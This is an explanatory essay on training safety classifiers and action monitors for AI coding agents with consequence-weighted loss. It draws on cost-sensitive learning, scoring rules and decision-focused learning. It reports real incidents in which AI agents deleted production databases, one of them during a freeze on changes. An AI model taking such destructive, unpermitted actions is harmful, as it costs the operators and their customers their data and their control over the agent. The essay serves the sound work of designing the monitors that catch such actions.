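# Should safety classifiers and monitors be trained on consequence-weighted loss?

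## The question and the four places where consequences can enter

Companies that run AI systems use other models to check them. A safety classifier scores a prompt, a reply or a post for how likely it is to break a safety policy. A monitor scores what an AI system does, such as the commands a coding agent tries to run, so that the operator can block suspect actions or send them to a person. Both make mistakes, and some mistakes do far more damage than others. Developers can account for that difference during training, or train as usual and account for it later. Machine learning researchers have argued over this choice for more than two decades.

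Suppose a monitor lets a coding agent delete a company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The next day it stops the same agent from overwriting a scratch file, which delays somebody for a moment. Agents have deleted production databases before. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that an agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a software firm serving car rental companies, in about nine seconds. The founder described thirty hours of disruption, though the hosting provider recovered the data. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a similar deletion by Replit's agent during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a harm scale from 0 to 10 on which deleting rows from a production database is a 7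 and overwriting a scratch file is a 0.

Accuracy, the share of decisions that a model gets right, counts each of these as one error. So does the ordinary way of training.

### From labelled examples to a decision

Training starts from labelled examples, which people or other models have already marked as harmful or harmless. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built theirs in matched pairs. For example, a request for a printer that can print passable twenty-pound notes might be paired with the same request about stage money. They used up to a million labels to train safety probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

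For each item the classifier produces a score *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item is harmful. The usual measure of how wrong the score is goes by the name of cross-entropy loss:

- if the item is harmful, the loss is −log *p*;
- if the item is harmless, the loss is −log(1 − *p*).

A harmful item with a score of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The model is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the model's parameters that would reduce the average loss fastest. The loss formula doesn't account for what happens if the item gets through. If a command that would destroy a database and a mildly rude joke are both labelled harmful and both scored 0.5, they incur the same loss, and training gives them equal weight.

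Classifiers in commercial use learn in much this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against attempts to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe in these defences learns from whole exchanges, each labelled harmful or not. Its loss is weighted, but the weights depend on the probe's own confidence at each point in the text, not on how bad the content is.

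Some monitors are prompted rather than trained on labels. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a general language model that uses a long written prompt to check an agent's commands before they run. Its designers control its caution through instructions, such as one to "err on the side of blocking". This kind of monitor has no task-specific loss to weight, so the question of weighted training arises only if somebody later trains it on labelled actions.

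A classifier gives each item a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags the item. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of producing the score (how likely is rain?) from the practical problem of acting on it (should I take an umbrella?). The library's default threshold is 0.5, which the manual describes as far from ideal for most uses. In the manual's example, doctors looking for tumours will accept many unnecessary follow-up tests to avoid missing a cancer, so they want a threshold well below 0.5.

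A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets pass. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves one unchanged. Each threshold gives a pair of rates, called the operating point. Cunningham and colleagues chose theirs based on false positives, setting the threshold in several tests so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

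One can also judge the scores without choosing a threshold, by their ranking quality, which is how well they put harmful items above harmless ones. The common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Wu and Wei found that on one of their tasks, telling true statements from false ones, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.944 as the underlying language model grew from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Like accuracy, AUROC does not reflect consequences, because every pair of items counts the same.

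### What the errors cost, and how rare harm changes the sums

A two-by-two table is the standard way to write down unequal consequences. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that the entries can measure things other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. The table below uses minutes. A harmful action that gets through counts as 1,800, based on the thirty hours at PocketOS. Any blocked action counts as one, on the assumption that the agent spends a minute looking for another way.

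| | The action is harmless | The action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor allows it** | 0 | 1,800 (false negative) |
| **The monitor blocks it** | 1 (false positive) | 1 |

The bottom right entry is 1, even though blocking a harmful action is correct, because all four entries must be measured from the same baseline and the agent loses its minute whether or not the blocked action was harmful. Elkan found that a well-known dataset on bank loans broke this rule. Its table assigned 0 to refusing a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank has the same amount of cash after either refusal.

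How much these consequences matter in total depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode. Those were a false-positive rate of 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real commands, and a recall of 83%, measured on only 52 real dangerous ones. The monitor catches 83 harmful actions and misses 17. It also flags about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so only about 2% of its flags are correct.

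Few flags are correct here because harmful actions are rare, not because the monitor is faulty. If one action in a hundred were harmful, about two in three flags would be correct at the same two rates. The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption, but real alerts seem scarce. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts across tens of millions of task runs, and many of those came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

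Accuracy ranks the monitors in this example the wrong way round. The working monitor is right about 99.6% of the time, while one that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. The cost table reverses the order, because the working monitor loses 30,600 minutes to missed harm and 4,083 to blocked actions, while the idle one loses 180,000. This result doesn't depend on the exact figure of 1,800 minutes per missed harmful action. The working monitor comes out ahead as long as the average is more than about 49 minutes. A rough harm weight, meaning how much one kind of error counts relative to another, is enough for this comparison, though finer choices may need a better one.

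The base rate also affects what a score means. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the items it scores at 20% are harmful. Matched pairs like Wu and Wei's are half harmful by construction, but harmful items are much rarer in live traffic. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that harmful and harmless items each look the same as they did in training. With this formula, a well-calibrated score of 90% on half-harmful data becomes about 0.09% where one action in 10,000 is harmful. Multiplying the uncorrected score by a harm weight would overstate the danger about a thousandfold in this case.

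### Where consequences can enter

*Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues) sorts the methods by whether costs enter before, during or after training. Costs can also enter at a fourth place, evaluation, when a developer measures a finished model by the harm its errors do.

Before training, consequences can enter through the labels and data. A developer can collect more examples of grave harms, duplicate existing ones, or change labels. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describe a method called MetaCost, which estimates how likely each training example is to belong to each class and then gives it the label with the lowest expected cost. This mostly changes the labels of borderline examples. A doubtful command, for example, is labelled "harmful" in the training set because wrongly allowing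 it is much worse than wrongly blocking it.

The second place is the training loss, which becomes consequence-weighted when the developer multiplies each example's cross-entropy by a harm weight. In a simple version from robotics, *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each example a weight of 1 + λ*c*, where *c* is the cost of the failure and λ sets how much costs matter. At λ = 0, training is ordinary. At λ = 1, with costs on Anthropic's 0 to 10 scale, an example of severity 7 would count eight times as much in the loss as one of severity 0 with the same score and label. Vanderschueren and colleagues note that this is equivalent to copying examples in proportion to their cost, so changing the loss and changing the data can have the same effect. A more radical option drops cross-entropy and minimises the expected cost of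 the resulting decisions. This is a form of decision-focused learning, which trains a model to improve the quality of decisions rather than the accuracy of predictions.

After training, the harm weights can be used to set the threshold or the review order. The costs in the table determine the right threshold, which is lower for kinds of error that do more damage if missed. Where people review the flags, the system can rank items by expected harm, which is the probability that an item is harmful multiplied by the harm expected if it is. A 2% chance of losing 1,800 minutes is an expected loss of 36 minutes, so it ranks above a 60% chance of losing five minutes, which is an expected loss of three. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a very large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Both uses require calibrated scores, and somebody has to know or estimate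 the harm when the decision is made.

The last place consequences can enter is the evaluation metric. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose dividing the cost of a model's errors by the cost of getting everything wrong. On a large set of online comments, one model had an error rate of 5.3% but a cost-weighted error of only 1.8%, so its mistakes were mainly on low-cost comments. These costs were based on how far annotators agreed that a comment was toxic, though, and a comment can be unmistakably toxic without being very harmful. Anthropic used severity instead when it had a model re-grade coding sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of those under manual approval, 6.3% contained unrequested harm at severity level 7 or above, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode.

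A model can be evaluated by harm however it was trained, and duplicating examples has much the same effect as weighting them in the loss. The dispute is therefore mainly between weighted training, which puts the harm weights into the loss, and weighting afterwards, which keeps an ordinary loss and applies the weights to the model's scores. These are not interchangeable, because weighted training can change how the model ranks items, while moving a single threshold changes only how many of the ranked items are flagged.

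The case for applying harm weights after training is that a probability does not depend on how much harm an error would cause. Elkan recommends training on the data without reweighting them, then using the estimated probabilities to choose the best decision. This lets an operator revise the harm weights without retraining the model. Dmochowski and colleagues prove that this approach is optimal in the limit of unlimited data if the model is flexible enough to express the true probabilities.

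Their paper also gives the main argument for weighted training. If a model cannot express the true probabilities, which version of it is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and training on an unweighted loss and then moving the threshold generally does not produce that version. A linear probe with a few thousand weights, reading a language model with billions of parameters, may well be unable to express the true probabilities. It will make some errors, and a consequence-weighted loss pushes them towards the cases where they do least damage.

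## What theory says when the classifier can learn the true probabilities

This section assumes that a classifier has unlimited data and is flexible enough to output the true probability of harm for every item. No real classifier meets these conditions, but assuming them lets us work out the right decision before asking how well a model can learn it. Dmochowski and colleagues proved that applying the weights after training is optimal in this setting. With a single fixed harm weight, weighted training leads to exactly the same decisions. The case for weighted training is stronger when some harms are much worse than others and nobody knows, at the moment of decision, how bad a particular one would be.

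### The threshold that follows from the costs

Write *q* for the true probability that an item is harmful, c_FP for the cost of a false positive and c_FN for the cost of a false negative. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *q*) · c_FP. Letting it pass is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of passing is *q* · c_FN. Elkan's rule is to take the cheaper option, which means flagging when *q* · c_FN is larger than (1 − *q*) · c_FP. Rearranging gives the threshold:

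flag when *q* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a chest X-ray on which missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for flagging is then 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, flagging a patient with a 2% chance of pneumonia has an expected loss of 0.98 and passing them has an expected loss of 1.98, so the system should flag. At a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is 0.995 for flagging and 0.495 for passing, so the system should not flag.

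Correct decisions often have costs too, like the minute the agent loses to any block in the earlier table. Vanderschueren and colleagues give the general formula, which replaces c_FP with the extra cost of flagging a harmless item rather than passing it, and c_FN with the extra cost of passing a harmful item rather than flagging it. For the table these are 1 and 1,799, so the monitor should block anything with more than a 1 in 1,800 chance of being harmful. Elkan points out that multiplying every entry in a cost table by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, leaves the best decisions unchanged. Only the ratio of the two extra costs matters, so an operator who can say that a miss is about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm doesn't need to estimate either cost separately.

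The same reasoning works when there are more than two possible actions. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) explains that choosing the action with the lowest expected loss for each item also minimizes expected loss overall. Suppose a miss has a loss of 99, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and sending an item to a person who never errs has a loss of 0.2. The best policy is then to pass items with less than about a 0.2% probability of being harmful, block those above 80%, and send the rest to the reviewer.

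In practice an operator has a score, not the true probability. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the same threshold is still the best one if the score is calibrated and the operator has no other information. The sums above then hold for each group of items with the same score. Calibration makes the threshold right for the scores at hand, but how much harm the system can prevent also depends on how well the scores rank the items. A classifier that gave every item the base rate as its score would be calibrated, but an operator could do no better with it than to flag everything or nothing.

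### What a harm weight does to the score

Now put the harm weight into the loss instead. Training multiplies the cross-entropy of each harmful example by *w* and leaves the harmless examples alone. Among items whose true probability of harm is *q*, a classifier that outputs *p* has an average loss of

−*wq* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is −*wq*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). Setting the slope to zero gives the output with the lowest loss:

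*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

Autor and colleagues derive the same result for any number of classes. The best output is *q* itself when *w* = 1, which is why ordinary training produces probabilities. When *w* = 99 and *q* = 0.02, the best output is 1.98/2.96, or about 0.67.

The change is easier to see in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. The formula multiplies the odds by *w*, so with a weight of 99, an item at 1 to 49 moves to 99 to 49. This adds log *w*, about 4.6, to every item's log-odds. A neural network classifier typically computes log-odds and then converts them to a probability as its last step, so an ideal network could make the whole adjustment by adding 4.6 to one constant in its final layer. What it had learned about recognizing harmful items could stay the same, and so would the order of the items, because all their log-odds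 rise by the same amount.

The weighted score is above 0.5 exactly when *wq* is larger than 1 − *q*, or equivalently when *q* is above 1/(1 + *w*). For a weight of 99, that is 0.01, the threshold from Elkan's rule. A cutoff of 0.5 on the weighted score flags the same items as a cutoff of 0.01 on the unweighted score, so weighted training has no advantage here.

The weighted classifier's scores are no longer probabilities. Only 2% of the items it scores at 0.67 are harmful. An operator who doesn't know about the weight could easily mistake the score for a probability and apply the 0.01 threshold to it. This would count the harm of a miss twice, and the system would flag every item with a true probability of harm above about 1 in 9,800. An operator who knows *w* can convert the scores back to probabilities, or convert a new threshold to the weighted scale. If misses became only 19 times as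 bad as false alarms, the threshold would be 0.05 on the unweighted score and 0.84 on the weighted score.

Elkan shows how to get the same effect by changing the mix of training examples. To move a classifier's effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.01, a developer can give each harmless example a weight of 1/99 or keep only one in 99 of them. A Bayesian classifier models harmful and harmless items separately, so this changes only its estimate of the base rate.

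Developers can also build in a harm weight without meaning to. In the earlier example of matched pairs, half the training data is harmful but only one live action in 10,000 is, so training is equivalent to giving harmful items a weight of 9,999. A threshold of 0.5 on that classifier suits an operator who thinks a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, recommends calibrated probabilities partly because they let an operator adjust the decision rule to account for both a new base rate and a new view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

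### One score for users with different costs

Ordinary cross-entropy produces true probabilities because it belongs to a family of losses called proper scoring rules. A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% cannot expect a better grade by announcing any other number, and strictly proper if every other number has a worse expected grade. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to at least 1952. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method because they needed to judge weather forecasts.

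Squared error, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, is also strictly proper, but absolute error is not. When the true chance of rain is 30%, the expected absolute error of a forecast *p* is 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*, which is smallest at *p* = 0, so the forecaster does best by saying that rain is impossible. Cross-entropy with a weight on harmful items isn't proper either, since the output that minimized it in the example above was 0.67, when the true probability was 0.02.

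The decision-focused loss that Vanderschueren and colleagues call average expected cost behaves like absolute error. If a miss costs 99, a false alarm costs 1 and the true probability is 2%, the expected loss for an output of *p* is 1.98(1 − *p*) + 0.98*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1. A perfectly trained classifier would output 1 for every item above the 1% threshold and 0 for every item below it. Those outputs are the right decisions for an operator with these costs but are of little use to an operator with different ones.

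This matters when a provider sells one classifier to many customers. Suppose a hospital considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a games company considers it 19 times as bad. Their thresholds are 0.01 and 0.05, so the hospital flags an item scored at 0.02 and the games company lets it pass. Both decisions are right given how each customer weighs the errors, and the provider only has to train the model once.

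Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, present an older result that links proper scoring rules more closely to the losses from errors. They describe each user by a number *c* between 0 and 1. The user loses *c* from a false positive and 1 − *c* from a false negative, so the user's threshold is also *c*. Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of these users' losses over all values of *c*, and the rules differ only in the weights.

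Squared error counts every value of *c* equally. Cross-entropy gives a user the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is 4 at *c* = 0.5 and about 101 at *c* = 0.01. So even "unweighted" cross-entropy training counts users for whom one error is 99 times as bad as the other about 25 times as heavily as users for whom both errors are equally bad. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), a paper on recognising speakers by voice, likewise treats a scoring rule as a model of one application of a detector or of a mixture of applications. AUROC can be interpreted similarly when the classifier is calibrated, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) considers its mixture of cost ratios undesirable.

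Reid and Williamson's formulas also show which users a wrong probability harms. Suppose an item has a true probability of 0.02 and a score of 0.03. A user with a threshold of 0.01 flags it either way, so the error doesn't affect them. It harms only users whose thresholds lie between 0.02 and 0.03, and it raises each one's expected loss by the difference between their threshold and the true probability. An operator with one fixed threshold therefore needs accurate scores only near that threshold, which matters when a model is too limited to be accurate everywhere.

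Newer work studies what one stream of predictions can guarantee to users with unknown costs, without assuming that the predictions are right. *U-Calibration* (2023) measures each user's regret, which is how much worse the user does by acting on the predictions than by always acting on the best fixed prediction. It gives a forecasting algorithm for which regret over *T* items grows at most in proportion to √*T*, whatever the user's costs. Regret per item therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, and the total over a million items is on the order of a thousand. In general, users would get the same rate by running their own learning algorithms tailored to their costs.

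This guarantee is modest for a safety monitor, because a user who acts on one fixed prediction either blocks everything or allows everything, and a useful monitor should do far better than that. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that some users could have much lower regret than √*T*. It examines whether a single algorithm can reach the best possible rate for every proper loss at once.

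### When severity varies and nobody knows it in advance

So far, every missed harm has counted equally. Suppose instead that each harmful training example has a severity *s*, the harm done if the item gets through. A grader might have assigned *s* after the event, but the monitor must decide using only the item's features *x*, such as the text of a command. Let *y* be 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and let *c* now stand for the loss from a false alarm.

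Passing the item costs *s* if it is harmful and nothing if it isn't. The expected cost of passing is therefore E[*s*·*y* | *x*], the average of *s* times *y* over all items with the features *x*. The expected cost of flagging is *c*(1 − *q*), as before. The right rule is:

flag when E[*s*·*y* | *x*] > *c*(1 − *q*).

The left side is the expected harm, which is *q* multiplied by the average severity of the items that turn out to be harmful. If every harm has the same severity, the rule reduces to Elkan's.

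For example, two commands might each have a 2% chance of being harmful. One deletes a log file in a test environment and, if harmful, would waste five minutes of somebody's time. The other deletes a production database and would waste 1,800 minutes. A false alarm wastes one minute, so flagging either command has an expected loss of 0.98 minutes.

| | Chance of harm | Severity in minutes | Expected harm if passed | Right decision |
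|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete the test log** | 2% | 5 | 0.1 | pass |
| **Delete the production database** | 2% | 1,800 | 36 | flag |

The true probability of harm is 0.02 for both commands, so a classifier that has learned it perfectly will flag both or neither at any single threshold. Flagging both would use 0.98 minutes on the log file to avoid an expected loss of 0.1 minutes, while flagging neither would save 0.98 minutes on the database but leave an expected loss of 36 minutes. A more accurate probability wouldn't help, because it doesn't measure how severe the harm would be.

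Sometimes the operator does know the severity beforehand, as a bank knows the size of a card payment. Each item can then have its own threshold, *c*/(*c* + *s*), which is 17% for the log file and 0.06% for the database. The difficulty arises when the system has to infer severity from the item's features.

Weighted training can solve it. Give each harmful example a weight equal to its severity and each harmless example a weight of *c*. The calculation that produced the log-odds shift now gives a best output of

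*p* = E[*s*·*y* | *x*] / (E[*s*·*y* | *x*] + *c*(1 − *q*)),

which is above 0.5 exactly when flagging is the right decision. The log deletion scores about 0.09 and the database deletion about 0.97. Unlike a fixed weight, severity weights also change the ranking. A third command with a 10% chance of costing five minutes would score about 0.36, well below the database deletion, although it is five times as likely to be harmful. This is the strongest theoretical case for a consequence-weighted loss. A single classifier learns expected harm relative to the cost of a false alarm, and nobody has to supply the severity when the system runs.

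Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) proved a general version of this result in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*. If a developer resamples the training data so that each example appears in proportion to the cost of misclassifying it, a classifier's expected cost on the original data equals its error rate on the resampled data multiplied by the average cost of an example. Any method that minimises errors on the resampled data therefore also minimises expected cost on the original data.

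Suppose a dataset contains the database deletion, the log deletion and 195 harmless examples, and that flagging a harmless example loses one minute. Getting every example wrong would lose 2,000 minutes, or about 10.15 per example. A classifier whose only mistake is to miss the database deletion is wrong on 0.5% of the original examples. That example makes up 90% of the redrawn data, so the classifier's error rate there is 90%. Multiplying 90% by 10.15 gives about 9.1 minutes per example, which matches the 1,800 minutes lost by missing the database deletion, spread over 197 examples.

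A developer can apply this theorem by passing the weights to the training algorithm. The alternative in the 2003 paper is to keep each example with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In this small dataset, that always keeps the database deletion but keeps each harmless example with a probability of only 1 in 1,800, so on average about one of the 197 examples remains. Discarding so many examples wouldn't matter with unlimited data. When data is limited, the paper's remedy is to repeat the sampling many times and combine the resulting classifiers.

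### Getting expected harm without a weighted loss

The theorem shows that cost-proportionate weighting optimizes for the right objective, but not that weighted training is the only way to do so. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, had earlier used two models on a similar problem, deciding whom a charity should ask for money. Each letter costs the charity $0.68 to post, and only about 5% of the people on its list respond. One model estimates the probability that a person will give, another estimates how much, and the charity should write only if the product is above $0.68. Somebody likely to give $10 is worth a letter if the chance of a gift is above 6.8%, while for somebody likely to give $50 a chance of 1.4% is enough. Because the threshold differs from person to person, the charity needs accurate probabilities,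 not just a ranking of who is most likely to give.

The first model would output 2% for both commands. The second model would output 5 for the first command and 1,800 for the second. Multiplying the two models' outputs for each command gives the expected harm in the table, which leads to the same decisions as severity-weighted training.

Ignoring donation amounts would do real damage in the charity data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues note in *Mining Customer Value* that people who are more likely to give tend to give less, so ranking by probability pushes the most valuable donors down the list. A monitor would have the same problem if the worst actions looked less suspicious than petty ones. Wang and colleagues also object to adding the amounts only at the end, because a probability model trained without them may neglect the few large donors. Their method, which used donation amounts while building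 the model, raised 41% more than the winner of the 1998 contest for which the charity data had been released. But it also searched for patterns differently, so the amounts may not account for the whole gain. In any case, the objection concerns models that learn imperfectly, because multiplying a correct probability by a correct estimate of the amount gives the correct expected donation.

However, the severity estimate must be the average among items that turn out harmful, not among all items with the same features. Suppose that 2% of a certain kind of deletion command are harmful, with an average loss of 400 minutes, while the harmless ones need about two minutes of tidying up. A severity model trained on all of these commands would predict about ten minutes. Multiplying that by 2% gives 0.2 minutes, which is less than the expected loss of 0.98 minutes from flagging, so the monitor would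 let the command pass. The correct figure is 2% of 400, or eight minutes, so the monitor should flag it.

In their companion paper, *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, Zadrozny and Elkan warn that probabilities and costs are generally not independent. They also point out that the charity knows the size of a gift only for people who gave, so the data for the cost model don't represent everyone on its list. They correct for this with a method from the economist James Heckman. A monitor's developer would face the same problem if graders assigned severities only to actions already recognised as harmful, because the severity model would also have to make predictions for actions nobody had flagged.

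Another option needs only one model and no weights in the loss. If severity varies mostly between kinds of harm and little within each kind, an ordinary classifier can output a probability for each kind. The expected harm is then the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the severity of that kind. An operator who decides that leaked passwords are twice as bad as previously thought can double one number without retraining the model. A classifier trained with severity weights would need retraining, because the old severity shaped what it learned. Moving its threshold would be enough only for a change in how bad false alarms are considered to be, which scales the odds of every item equally.

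## What theory says when the model, the data or the reviewers are limited

Classifiers are often too simple to learn everything that the right decisions depend on. A linear probe, for example, can only compute a weighted sum of a network's activations. When a classifier is too simple, the training loss determines which mistakes it makes, and moving the threshold afterwards may not correct them.

### A model that must choose where to be wrong

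Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 commands. Of these, 90 delete files from a test folder and would each waste five minutes. Another ten touch the production database, and each would destroy production data and waste 1,800 minutes. The other 900 do neither and are harmless. Blocking a harmless command wastes one minute, and blocking a harmful one wastes none. A monitor that checked for both test-folder deletions and production database access would make no mistakes, but this one is so simple that it can check for only one of them.

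For each clue, the table gives the monitor's lowest possible total cross-entropy, first without weights and then with the severity weights from the previous section. The last column gives the fewest minutes the monitor can lose with the best threshold.

| Clue the monitor uses | Unweighted loss | Severity-weighted loss | Minutes lost at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletes from the test folder** | 55 | 3,618 | 900 |
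| **Touches the production database** | 302 | 859 | 450 |

Ordinary training makes the monitor rely on the test-folder clue, because that clue identifies 90 of the 100 harmful commands. The monitor then gives the ten grave commands the same score as the 900 harmless ones. No threshold can separate them, so the operator's best option is to block everything and lose 900 minutes. Severity-weighted training makes the monitor rely on the production clue instead, which halves the operator's loss, although the monitor can then no longer recognise the petty deletions. Weighted training does better here only because the monitor can use just one clue, and if it could use both, either kind of training would do.

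Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to any decision that depends on a prediction. The standard version comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, who judge a prediction by the cost of the decision it leads to. Write *c* for the true costs, ĉ for the predicted costs and *w*\*(ĉ) for the decision that would be cheapest if the prediction were right. The loss is then the regret:

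regret = *c* · *w*\*(ĉ) − *c* · *w*\*(*c*).

Elmachtoub and Grigas define the SPO ("smart predict-then-optimize") loss as the true cost of the decision made minus the true cost of the best decision. It is a stricter standard than the regret in *U-Calibration*, which compares a user's results with those of the best fixed prediction.

For a monitor, the prediction can be a single number, the extra minutes lost if it passes a command rather than blocking it. Suppose the true figure for a database deletion is 1,800 minutes and the model predicts 2. The prediction is off by 1,798 minutes, but the monitor still blocks the command, so the regret is zero. Suppose the true figure for a log deletion is 5 minutes and the model predicts −0.5. The prediction is off by only 5.5 minutes, but the monitor passes the command, so the regret is 5 minutes. Squared error would penalise the database prediction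 about 100,000 times as heavily as the log prediction, although only the log prediction leads to a wrong decision.

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the difference with a choice between two routes whose costs follow curves. They fit a straight line to each route's cost, and the system switches routes where the lines cross. The least-squares lines follow the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place. The lines fitted by regret fit the data poorly but lead to the right choice for every training example. In their shortest-path experiments, the advantage of decision-focused training generally grew as the straight-line model fit the true costs less well.

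### Why regret is hard to train on

Gradient descent adjusts a model according to how small changes in its predictions affect the loss. Small changes almost never affect regret. If the prediction for the log deletion rises from −0.5 to −0.4, the monitor still passes the command and the regret is still five. The regret drops to zero only when the prediction crosses zero, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the crossing, where it is undefined.

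Researchers get round this with surrogate losses, which have useful gradients and stand in for regret during training. Elmachtoub and Grigas propose one called SPO+, which is never lower than the regret and is convex, so it has no misleading local minima in the predictions. In their notation it is

max over *w* of (*c* − 2ĉ) · *w*, plus 2ĉ · *w*\*(*c*), minus *c* · *w*\*(*c*),

where *w* ranges over all permitted decisions. For a choice between passing and blocking, write *d* for the true extra cost of passing and *d̂* for the prediction. When blocking is right, the formula reduces to max(0, *d* − 2*d̂*). The log deletion then has a loss of 6 at a prediction of −0.5 and 5.8 at −0.4, so training pushes the prediction upwards. When labels are +1 and −1 and all errors cost the same, Elmachtoub and Grigas show that SPO+ is equivalent to the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers.

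They also prove that minimising SPO+ minimises regret when the data's distribution is fully known and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. The costs of an agent's actions do not vary in this way, since most actions do no harm and a few are disastrous. For example, the monitor should block the database deletion from the previous section, even though it is harmful only 2% of the time. But the prediction with the lowest average SPO+ loss is −0.5, which would lead the monitor to allow the deletion. Of every 100 cases, raising the prediction increases the loss on the 98 harmless ones and reduces it on the two harmful ones, at the same rate per case however severe the harm. Training a monitor with SPO+ on the harm each action actually caused could therefore make it worse at preventing disasters.

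A newer surrogate avoids this failure by weighting examples. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) multiplies each example's squared error by the size of its cost vector and trains the model to predict only the vector's direction. If the vector's two entries for a monitor are the harm from passing and the minute lost to a false alarm, a harmful example gets a weight equal to its severity and a harmless one a weight of 1. This is severity-weighted training with squared error in place of cross-entropy. For the database command, the model's best output for "block" is about 0.97, the same as with weighted cross-entropy in the previous section.

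*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) also turns regret into weights, but bases them on the errors of a first model. This model is trained on an accuracy-based loss. In a second round of training, each example is weighted by the first model's regret on it divided by that model's ordinary loss on it. Examples without regret get the average weight, because a weight of zero would remove them from training. Decision-focused learning and consequence-weighted loss therefore overlap considerably.

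### When plain estimation wins

The case for training directly on the cost of decisions is weaker when the model can represent the true relationship between features and costs. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compare this decision-based training with ordinary estimation for a family of problems that includes classification. In their simplest example, the better of two actions depends on whether an average cost is above or below zero, and that cost rises linearly with a feature *x*. The slope is given, so the model only has to learn where the line crosses zero. With *n* noisy examples, the average regret of ordinary estimation falls in proportion to 1/*n*. In their simulations, the regret of decision-based training fell roughly as 1/*n*^(2/3). At these rates, cutting regret tenfold takes ten times as much data with ordinary estimation and about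 30 times as much with decision-based training.

Plain estimation learns faster because it uses more of the information in each example. A cost measured far from the crossing point still helps to locate the line. Training on decisions compares only the total cost of different cut-offs, and every cut-off between two neighbouring examples has the same total. In the worst case, both methods improve only as 1/√*n*. Plain estimation is faster in problems where few items are close to a tie between actions, which Hu and colleagues argue is the normal situation.

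They also tested route planning on a grid with 40 road segments whose costs depended on five features in a complicated way. Because training on regret itself was impractical, they used SPO+. Their results differed by type of model:

- With a model that had the right form, plain estimation did better.
- With a straight-line model, which was too simple, SPO+ did better, though Hu and colleagues note that the best result from such a model can still be bad.
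- With a flexible model that could approximate the true costs, plain estimation did better again and came close to the results with the right form.

For a developer whose probe is too simple, a more flexible probe may therefore help more than a different loss.

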